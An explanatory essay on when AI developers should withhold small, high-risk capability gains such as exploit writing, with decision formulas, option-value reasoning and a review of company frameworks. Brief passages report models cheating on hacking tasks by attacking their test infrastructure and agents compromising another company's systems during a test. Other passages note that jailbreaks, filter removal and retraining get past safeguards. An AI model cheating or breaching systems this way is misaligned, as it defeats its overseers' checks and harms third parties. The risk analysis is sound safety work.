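# When AI developers should give up small capability gains that carry most of the risk

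## What it means to give up part of a model's capability

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train general-purpose AI models on huge collections of text, images and code. These models can write, translate, program and carry out long tasks on a computer, but the same training also gives them some abilities that people could misuse to do serious damage. A developer worried about one of these abilities can hold it back and release the rest of the model, though people who would have used that ability well then lose it. This option is most attractive when those people seem to lose little and the ability seems very dangerous.

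Computer security is one example. A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of one. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps the people who maintain the software, because they can usually repair a flaw once they know about it. Attackers need exploits, but most maintainers don't. Professional testers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real or to rehearse an attack with the owner's permission. For Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic set out to block the automatic writing of exploits but not all searching for vulnerabilities, because it judged that defenders gain more than attackers do from learning what needs fixing. The two skills are partly separable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a model almost level with the stronger Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them.

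### Increments, benefits and risks

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A capability increment is one separable addition to what a model can do, or to what its developer allows it to do. Examples include writing exploits and cloning a person's voice. Letting an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions) spend money without asking anyone is also an increment, even though it doesn't make the model smarter.

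The marginal benefit of an increment is the value it adds to what the model already offers. For exploit writing, this is its value to someone whose model already finds flaws, writes patches and reads server logs. That is much less than the value of AI to computer security as a whole.

Marginal risk is the expected harm that an increment of capability adds, and it can only be measured against a chosen baseline. In a hypothetical case from Anthropic, a user gets a model past its safeguards (a "jailbreak") and has it find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could then find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output adds no risk and the severity rating drops to zero. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define marginal risk in much the same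 way, against existing models and other technologies. They also point out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large total.

Uplift is the help a model gives a person towards causing harm, beyond what that person could have got from other sources. It depends on the person and the tools they already have, so the same answer may help a beginner a lot and an expert not at all. Marginal risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people would misuse the help and how much damage each of them could do.

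Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. The label alone is little help in deciding which capabilities to restrict. Anthropic regards all security capabilities as dual-use and sorts them by how much they favor attackers or defenders. It prohibits ransomware and other malware because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. It classes exploit development as high-risk dual use. Security professionals develop exploits every day, and whether the work is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic treats searches for flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, and patching, debugging and log analysis as benign.

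### Where a developer can hold something back

There are six points at which a developer can give something up, running from the choice of training data to the release date.

| What the developer does | Who loses what | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves data or tasks out of training | Every user loses the skill, and perhaps some neighbouring skills | Only by training further, which can be expensive |
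| Trains the model to decline | Every user loses the answers, though the skill stays in the model | Yes, by retraining |
| Blocks requests with a separate filter | People whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones lose answers | Yes, by adjusting the filter |
| Limits who may use the capability | People who cannot prove their identity and purpose lose access | Yes, in both directions |
| Limits tools and autonomy | Users lose speed, and some tasks stay unfinished | Yes, by changing permissions |
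| Delays release | Everyone loses time, and the developer loses sales | The delay ends, but nobody gets the time back |

The most thorough way to give up a capability is to leave the relevant material out of training. Bengio and colleagues write that some kinds of training data contribute disproportionately to dangerous abilities. Virology papers may make a model more helpful with hazardous biology, and an image generator trained on nude photographs can produce fake ones of real people. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, as Anderljung and Hazell recount in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). According to Roland and colleagues, it is hard to elicit the missing skill from a model trained without the material, or to add it by retraining. But a developer that also wants to serve virologists then has to train a second model,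 which costs too much at the scale of the leading systems.

Training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove its skill at carrying them out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on computer attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. Developers can also try to remove a skill from a finished model, which is called unlearning, but Roland and colleagues cite work in which retraining on a few examples quickly restored the skill.

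The separate filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those in a restricted area. Classifiers make mistakes, and the developer can choose which kind they make more often. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin, meaning that its classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. This hindered programmers looking for flaws in their own code. Anthropic later relaxed part of the restriction in Opus 5, allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocking them in compiled programs, where attackers more often look. It then allowed the source code searches in Fable 5.1 as well.

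Limiting who can use a capability keeps it available to some users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October 2026, individuals who verified their identity could get help with analysing malware and confirming security flaws. Help with exploit development began at the second of three tiers, which only organisations could join. Access can differ greatly between users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, answered 95% of advanced security requests in testing, compared with 1.5% for the general model.

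With agents, the capability to give up may be a permission rather than a skill. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the distinctive danger of AI-run science to combining knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical execution in one automated system. Its recommendations include restricting autonomous purchasing and synthesis, and requiring a human to authorise high-risk experiments. Both kinds of limit have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that a sandbox, a sealed environment from which an agent cannot directly affect the world, also stops it from finishing some tasks, and a human reviewer can start approving requests out of habit.

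Delaying a model gives up time rather than capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a level at which its risk policy requires stronger safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It had also held a model back in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. Developers seldom rely on one measure. For Astra, OpenAI combined the delay with refusal training, classifiers and a small first group of testers for advanced security work. It also warned ordinary users that the checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

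### Why open weights are different

Filters, vetting and limits on tools mostly depend on the model running on computers its developer controls. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download and run them. Anderljung and Hazell report that early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that users could disable by deleting a few lines of code. Refusal training is not much more robust, since users can remove it by retraining the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that developers can see little or nothing of what people do with a model on their own machines.

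A skill that the developer left out of training stays out, at least against modest efforts to restore it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training data prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with enough data and computing power to recover part of the skill.

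The larger difference is that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can grant or withdraw a capability later, whereas nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. This is a reason to be more cautious about a capability gain in an open model than about the same gain in a model behind a company's interface. Hardware costs slightly limit who can run an open model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the basic hardware for running DeepSeek v3, a leading open model in early 2025, costs $256,000 or more, though renting is often more affordable. Caution also has a drawback, because open models serve researchers and communities that could never afford to train their own.

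### Neighbouring decisions

Giving up a small part of a model's capability is a much smaller step than not building the model. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure its training infrastructure. Such a pause delays every use of the future model, including the harmless ones, so only a correspondingly larger danger would justify making it permanent.

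Refusing a single harmful request is also different from giving up a capability. When a model refuses to help someone extort a hospital, nobody with a decent purpose loses anything. A developer that withholds exploit writing also turns away people it would help if it could tell who they were. Anthropic expected to block high-risk dual-use work in Fable 5 only until it had better ways of limiting access to people it knew to be trustworthy. Many requests fall between these two cases. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is too crude for security work, and proposes judging each prompt on several dimensions that bear on the balance between attack and defence. As such judgements improve, developers need to withhold less from all users.

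Some safety improvements take no capability away from users, so developers have every reason to make them, whatever they think about withholding capabilities. For example, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, and it was better than Sol at finding flaws and developing exploits.

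### The argument in four premises

The case for giving up an increment runs as follows.

1. Most of the risk comes from a small part of what the model can do.
2. The developer can separate that part from the rest.
3. Withholding it costs users little.
4. Withholding it lowers total harm, even though others may supply the same thing.

Therefore the developer should give that part up.

The first premise fits exploit writing fairly well but fits the automated laboratory badly, because the laboratory's danger comes from combining its components, and no single one accounts for most of it.

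A drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn shows how the second premise can fail. MegaSyn designs new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers reversed this setting in 2021 so that the tool rewarded toxicity. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The tool uses the same knowledge to avoid toxic molecules as it does to design them, so a developer could hardly remove one ability and keep the other. The developer could still filter the outputs, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. Programming is a less extreme case. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives strong coding ability as an example of something highly valuable to legitimate users that could also help attackers.

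Whether the loss is small depends on the user. Most users would never notice that a model cannot write exploits, but penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's consent, need exploits to do their job. Anderljung and Hazell say that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and offer a ratio for weighing it. Some of the losses are indirect. For instance, academics who lose access to the leading models can no longer scrutinise them on everyone else's behalf.

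Developers have the least control over the fourth premise. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) explores ways to give defenders security capabilities that developers restrict for others, and concedes that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's have in some cases competed closely with proprietary ones. Anthropic accounted for this in its rules for Fable 5, which aim to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find and permit searches for those that many of them could. Anderljung and Hazell argue, in the case of toxins, that reducing the number of people able to cause harm has some value even if a determined few can train their own model. That value depends on how many people would train their own, and on how soon a rival developer releases a model with the same capability.

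Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting a capability are that the potential harm is high, a targeted restriction exists, and measures elsewhere are insufficient. The last condition belongs under the fourth premise. If the firms that synthesise chemicals already screen their orders well, withholding a toxin model prevents less harm than it seems to. When the third premise fails, withholding can still be justified if the potential harm is large enough. A capability that could contribute to mass deaths may be worth giving up even if legitimate users lose a lot. The four premises together are enough to justify withholding, but a developer can have good reason to withhold without all of them.

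## How to compare a small gain with the risk it carries

A model can do far more good than harm overall even if one of its abilities is harmful on balance. A developer that only asks whether the whole model is worth releasing will miss this, because the model's other benefits outweigh that harm. A developer has to compare benefit and harm separately for each capability gain it could hold back.

This example uses invented figures, which could be in millions of dollars a year. Expected harm is the sum of the sizes of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

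| Part of the model | Benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistance | 900 | 20 | 880 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Writing exploits | 10 | 65 | −55 |
| Whole model | 970 | 100 | 870 |

The full model has a net benefit of 870 and easily passes a test of the whole product, since its benefits are almost ten times its harms. Removing exploit writing raises the net benefit to 925, because it eliminates 65% of the harm and only about 1% of the benefit. Finding vulnerabilities does some harm too, but the developer should keep that capability because it does four times as much good. The value of the rest of the model doesn't affect the decision to remove exploit writing, which would still do 55 more harm than good if general assistance were worth 9,000.

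### The rule in real-world terms

The example assumes that holding back exploit writing prevents all 65 units of harm and costs only the 10 units of benefit. Neither is likely, so a usable rule needs five quantities:

- *H* is the expected harm from the increment.
- *a* is the share of that harm that would happen anyway, for instance because attackers have other tools.
- *e* is the share of the remaining harm that the restriction prevents.
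- *b* is the benefit lost with the increment itself.
- *c* is the collateral loss, the harmless usefulness that goes because the restriction reaches beyond its target.

The developer should give the increment up when

*e*(1 − *a*)*H* > *b* + *c*

The left side is the harm prevented and the right side is the benefit lost. Suppose half the harm would happen anyway and the restriction stops 90% of the rest. With *H* = 65, *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.9, the left side is 29.25. The benefit lost directly is still 10, so the developer gains at most 19.25 by withholding, compared with 55 in the simple version.

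The decision flips once *c* passes 19.25, which is about 2% of the 960 units of benefit that remain. A clumsy filter could easily do that much damage (a later section covers the measurements). If there is no collateral loss, the decision flips when *a* passes about 0.83. With *a* at 0.5 and no collateral loss, the restriction only has to stop 31% of the remaining harm to be worthwhile. So in this example, a precise restriction that misses two thirds of the misuse is better than a thorough one that loses 3% of the remaining benefit.

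Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff reaches the same comparison by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use, which for the whole model above is 100/970, or about 0.10. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of harm a restriction prevents divided by the share of benefit it removes. In the example, the restriction prevents 29.25% of the harm and, without collateral loss, removes 1.03% of the benefit, so the ratio is about 28. The product is 2.9, the same as 29.25 divided by 10, and any product above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it removes benefit. A restriction can therefore be justified even when a model's benefits greatly exceed its harms, if it removes a much larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

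Anderljung and Hazell split targetedness further into how often the restriction catches misuse rather than harmless use, and how much it affects each kind of use once caught. The effects can differ because a blocked attacker may rephrase the request ten times, while a blocked student gives up.

The baseline enters the rule through *a*, and a developer can choose one that makes the added risk look small. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that risk can build up unnoticed over many releases if the baseline rises with it. Percentages can also mislead, so *H* has to be an absolute amount. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise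 in deaths from heart attacks means far more victims than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### An attempt to measure the harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the same product for a world without AI. They estimated that open access through a public interface to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year.

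The range around that figure is very wide. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar result scales with that estimate, so this uncertainty alone puts the additional harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assumed the attack volumes, the success rates and the effect of restricting access. They therefore make only one strong claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, which holds across the whole interval. They take the $1 billion reference point from Californian law. For access limited to vetted users, whether the added harm exceeds $1 billion depends on the assumptions.

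The estimate also leaves out everything AI does for defenders, which would fall under *b* and *c* in the decision rule. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and commodity malware, and the researchers judge that defensive AI is most mature against these attacks. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of that part, the total would drop to $30.7 billion. If it cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion from more sophisticated attacks would remain.

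This breakdown fits poorly with the premise that risk sits in a small, separable part of the model. A phishing email needs fluent, persuasive prose rather than an exploit, and writing such prose is part of general assistance. Anderljung and Hazell observe that phishing emails are hard to tell from marketing emails, and that stopping a model from writing the first kind could noticeably interfere with its ability to write the second. So *e* is low and *c* is high for the largest block of estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues concede that the dominance of these crude attacks is a modelling choice rather than a finding. But if it is roughly right, a developer that withholds exploit writing leaves most of the additional harm in place. Withholding exploit writing can still be worthwhile, because so few users need exploits.

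### Increments that are dangerous only together

So far, each increment's harm has been independent of the others. Suppose instead that one increment lets a model design dangerous molecules and another lets it order supplies and run a laboratory. Each causes 5 units of harm alone, but together they cause 60. The first increment's benefit is 20 units and the second's is 30.

| What the developer releases | Benefit | Harm | Net |
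|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Design only | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Laboratory only | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Both | 50 | 60 | −10 |

The first increment counted adds 5 units of harm and the second adds 55, so which one carries the risk depends on the order. A developer that tests each increment on its own will approve both and end up at −10. A developer that starts from the full model and asks what each increment adds will find 55 units of harm against 20 or 30 of benefit, remove both, and end up at zero. The best choice is to keep the laboratory and drop the design skill, which the developer can find only by comparing the totals for each combination. Assigning half of the 60 units of harm to each increment doesn't help with the decision, because removing either one prevents 55 units, not 30.

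Each new increment doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten increments make 1,024. In practice, a developer can only check the combinations that look dangerous. It also has to reopen old decisions, because an increment that was safe in January may not be safe when combined with one added in March.

Improvements often combine in this way because attacks have stages. In the model that Anterola and colleagues use, an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attack has two stages with a 10% chance each, its overall chance is 1%. Raising one stage to 90% brings the total to 9%, and raising both brings it to 81%. Each improvement alone adds 8 percentage points, but together they add 80.

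In tests, too, a moderate gain in average progress can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished six times out of ten.

Building a biological weapon involves a similar chain of steps, but several of them require materials and laboratory skill rather than information. While those steps remain hard, even a great deal of help with planning may hardly change the overall chance of success. A capability gain that automates laboratory work could make those steps easier, and so increase the harm from information the developer released long before.

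Blocking one route reduces risk less when attackers have a second route to the same goal. If they can get into a network by phishing or through a software flaw, and each independently works 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time. Blocking only one route lowers this to 90%. Each restriction looks almost useless alone, but the two together may be well worth having. A restriction therefore reduces risk more than it seems to when it applies to one stage of a chain, and less when it applies to one of several routes.

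### Rare catastrophes

Most of an average can come from one unlikely event, and the average alone doesn't show this. Suppose that 15 of the 65 units of harm from exploit writing come from ordinary crime and the other 50 come from a single scenario, such as a long failure of a national power grid. That scenario would cause 500,000 units of harm, and the developer puts its probability at one in 10,000 a year.

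If the true probability is one in 100,000, *H* falls to 20 and the left side of the rule falls to 9, just below the benefit of 10, so the developer should release exploit writing. If it is one in 1,000, *H* rises to 515 and the left side to about 232. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities. Koessler and colleagues write that AI has produced few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare events of this kind. It helps somewhat to calculate how likely the event must be for withholding the capability to be the better choice. Here that threshold is about one in 69,000, and experts who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

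Many people also think that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The Dutch nuclear rules that Koessler and colleagues describe reflect this view. They allow an accident that kills ten people a probability of one in 100,000 a year, but require one that kills a hundred to be a hundred times less likely, when ten times would be enough to keep expected deaths the same. A developer could do the same by giving extra weight to the catastrophic part of *H*, but its decision would then depend even more on the number it knows least about.

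### Who gains and who is harmed

The rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. The testers who gain from exploit writing are the developer's customers, but the patients whose operations a ransomware attack delays probably are not.

This gives developers a reason to apply the rule badly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that maximises its profit minus a fraction of the harm it causes. If that fraction is a tenth, the developer counts the 29.25 units of preventable harm as about 2.9, and keeps exploit writing whenever the capability earns more than that. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find more generally that firms adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because they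 have more legitimacy and better incentives than developers.

A single value of *a* also hides differences between attackers. Commey argues that a state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a model or find a substitute, while most opportunists and many small defenders cannot. Suppose opportunists and well-resourced attackers each cause half of the 65 units, and *a* is 0.05 for opportunists and 0.95 for well-resourced attackers. The average is still 0.5 and the restriction still prevents 29.25 units, but 95% of the harm prevented would have come from opportunists. If only a well-resourced attacker could bring down the power grid, the restriction does very little to prevent that catastrophe, even though the catastrophe accounts for most of *H*. A developer should therefore estimate *a* separately for each group and each kind of harm before multiplying.

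### When a release cannot be undone

Economists have a standard way of thinking about irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for natural land that someone wants to develop. Developing the land now rules out preserving it later, but preserving it now leaves both choices open. If people will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called the option value or quasi-option value.

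Publishing a model's weights is a similar step. Suppose a capability gain would bring a benefit of 10 a year for two years, and withholding it would prevent harm of either 5 a year, with 80% probability, or 25 a year, with 20% probability. The expected harm is 9 a year, so a developer that compares only averages will release it, expecting a net gain of 1 a year, or 2 in total.

If the developer waits a year and learns the true harm, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second year, it releases if the harm is 5, for a gain of 5, and withholds if the harm is 25. The expected gain is 0.8 × 5 = 4, twice as much as from releasing at once.

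Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Write *X* for the net value of having the increment in the second year. The option value is

E[max(0, *X*)] − max(0, E[*X*])

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the developer gets if it decides after learning *X*, and the second is what it gets if it has to decide beforehand. In the example this is 4 − 1 = 3. The difference can never be negative, because a developer that has learned *X* can always make the choice it would have made in ignorance. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk. It does depend on learning, and Fisher stresses that postponing is worth nothing extra if the delay brings no information. The 3 is not all profit, since waiting also costs the 1 that the developer would have gained in the first year. Traeger (2014), in *On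 option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, here 3, from the net advantage of waiting, here 2.

How the developer learns can change the answer completely.

| What the developer does | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Releases the weights now | 2 |
| Waits a year and learns the harm | 4 |
| Waits a year and learns nothing | 1 |
| Offers the increment on its own servers, learns from use and withdraws it if the harm is high | 5 |

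The last two rows contain the main reply to the case for waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a society that learns about risks over time should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms can be discovered only through real use. Society then learns nothing about them by waiting, and faster adoption can be best, especially when it is reversible. In his model, this can be true even if the first step loses on average by itself. For example, with a benefit of 10, an even chance of damage worth 25, and a discount factor of 0.9 for the second period, the first period loses 2.5 on average, but the chance to continue only if there is no damage is worth 4.5.

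Gans's argument concerns harms such as misinformation, job losses and ordinary threats to computer security. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe, where the first harm observed is the disaster itself. It does support trying out a capability on servers the developer controls when the worst likely outcome is tolerable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly recommends that companies adopting AI run a limited pilot, so they can learn while keeping the larger decision open. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the downside is bounded and there is a real choice to make later. A developer may find it hard to withdraw a feature it has promised its customers.

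Waiting can also do irreversible damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, if a developer withholds a model that would have helped defenders repair a flaw, attackers may steal data in the meantime, and nobody can undo that theft. When a developer does pause to learn, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that learning first is best if safety research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful. A developer should postpone the pause only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date, and even then the later pause may be too hazardous.

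We have little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to wait and learn accounted for more than 75% of what people would pay. For AI, option value is a good reason to demand more than a bare surplus before publishing weights, but no one can yet say how much more.

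### Guesswork

*H*, *a* and *e* are guesses, and multiplying them may only make them look scientific. Commey's model shows how much the result can depend on the analyst's choices. It compares four release policies over 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and each policy is best in some of them. Strictly controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs stay within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges are wide. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk and can use the uncertainty to do so. Estimates of benefits are hardly more reliable. Shipping regulators have used company revenue to estimate an industry's social benefits, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific advance.

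A developer doesn't need exact numbers, only to know which side of the threshold they fall on. In the worked example, with no collateral loss, exploit writing is worth giving up as long as *H* is above 22, so the estimate of 65 could be almost three times too high without changing the decision. That margin is less reassuring when even a serious attempt, such as that of Anterola and colleagues, starts from a figure with a tenfold range. The calculation is still useful if the answer is the same across the whole range, as theirs is for public access. Otherwise, the developer at least learns which quantity to measure next.

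Koessler and colleagues point out that companies that refuse to estimate risk still judge it implicitly whenever they release a model. They advise using risk estimates to inform release decisions but not to determine them, at least until the estimates improve. To make the estimates harder to bias, they suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack.

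### Rights and fairness

Some critics would object to weighing gains against harms even if both could be measured perfectly. Anderljung and Hazell cite DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs, as a capability that does more harm than good, but most people would object to it even if millions of users loved it. The users' pleasure doesn't seem like something that could outweigh the wrong to the person in the picture.

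In practice a developer can treat rights as limits and apply the rule only to what is left.

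## How company frameworks and risk thresholds settle release decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release as it stands, but none of these policies uses a calculation like the ones above to decide. Most of them list dangerous abilities and the precautions for each. The industry calls these policies frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had one by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the frameworks a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

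### Three ways to decide

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

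A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. It doesn't include probabilities. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical weapons.

A cost-benefit test weighs expected harm against gain, as in the previous section.

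These rules can disagree about the same model. In the invented model, general assistance does 20 units of harm and 900 of good, finding vulnerabilities does 15 of harm and 60 of good, and writing exploits does 65 of harm and 10 of good. If the risk threshold for the whole model is 150 units, the model passes with exploit writing included. If the threshold is 50, the model fails, and exploit writing is the only single part whose removal brings it below the limit. If the threshold is 30, the developer has to remove vulnerability finding as well, though it does four times as much good as harm. Because a risk threshold doesn't account for benefits, it picks out the right increment only if the limit happens to be set at the right level.

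A capability threshold for exploit writing applies to the increment whatever its estimated benefit and harm, which is useful when nobody trusts the estimates. But the developer would respond the same way if exploit writing were worth 100 units and did more good than harm. A cost-benefit test of the whole model would approve everything, including exploit writing, because the total benefit is 970 units and the total harm is 100. A cost-benefit test of each part gives the best answer here but needs the most estimates.

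### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the first two rules. People care about risk, but estimates of it are unreliable. Testers can measure abilities better, but test scores don't show how much danger is acceptable. So a company should first decide how much risk it would accept, then build a risk model, a map of the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. It should use this map to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on to make release decisions.

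Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model helps someone shut down a regional power grid, and expects 100 groups a year to try. Each group's chance of success must then stay below about 1 in 100,000. If safeguards stop nine out of ten groups, the company can accept a more capable model that gives each remaining group a 1 in 10,000 chance. The company therefore has to set its capability threshold and safeguards together, which is hard to see if it starts from a list of alarming skills.

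Setting a risk threshold before testing makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable all along. A threshold also lets the company replace a safeguard with a better one, and can show whether some dangers are getting too much attention and others too little. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate.

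Since 2024, companies have adopted the capability thresholds but mostly left out the limits on risk that were supposed to justify them. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't say what probability it would accept. Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives some numbers, but they are scores on tests of a model's capabilities and behavior. In an example for biological weapons, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely in at least 80% of ordinary tests and 40% of tests with adversarial attacks, but those rates don't show how likely a biological attack is.

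Abilities have also become harder to measure than the argument assumed. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer ties each threshold to a fixed level of safeguards, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI is moving in a similar direction for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

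Koessler and colleagues expected companies to judge risk more directly once risk estimates improved. Companies have started doing so while the estimates are still rough, partly because capability tests have become worse at ruling out danger.

### Risk compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step method for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models, which is the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. The steps are applied here to an open model that writes exploits.

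1. Identify the threat, such as criminals using the exploits to put ransomware on hospital computers.
2. Estimate the risk without the open model, since these criminals can already buy exploits.
3. Examine existing defences, such as backups and software updates.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk, for instance by comparing attackers with and without it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could cope with the addition, perhaps by running the same model on their own code.
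6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Steps 2 and 3 help estimate *a*, the share of harm that would happen anyway, and step 5 can lower *H*. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but this didn't show that the models were safe.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that, with a new model available, cyberattacks do 165 units of harm a year.

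| Baseline | Harm in the baseline | Harm the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose AI | 100 | 65 |
| The best models of a fixed past date | 110 | 55 |
| Tools already in wide use | 130 | 35 |
| Today's market, with rivals' newest models | 150 | 15 |

A developer that allows 20 units of added harm would release the model under the last baseline and restrict it under the others.

Companies use a mix of these baselines. Meta's framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for measuring how much a model helps with new biological weapons. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novice weapon makers with what they could get from the tools of 2021, but it also considers other companies' current models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

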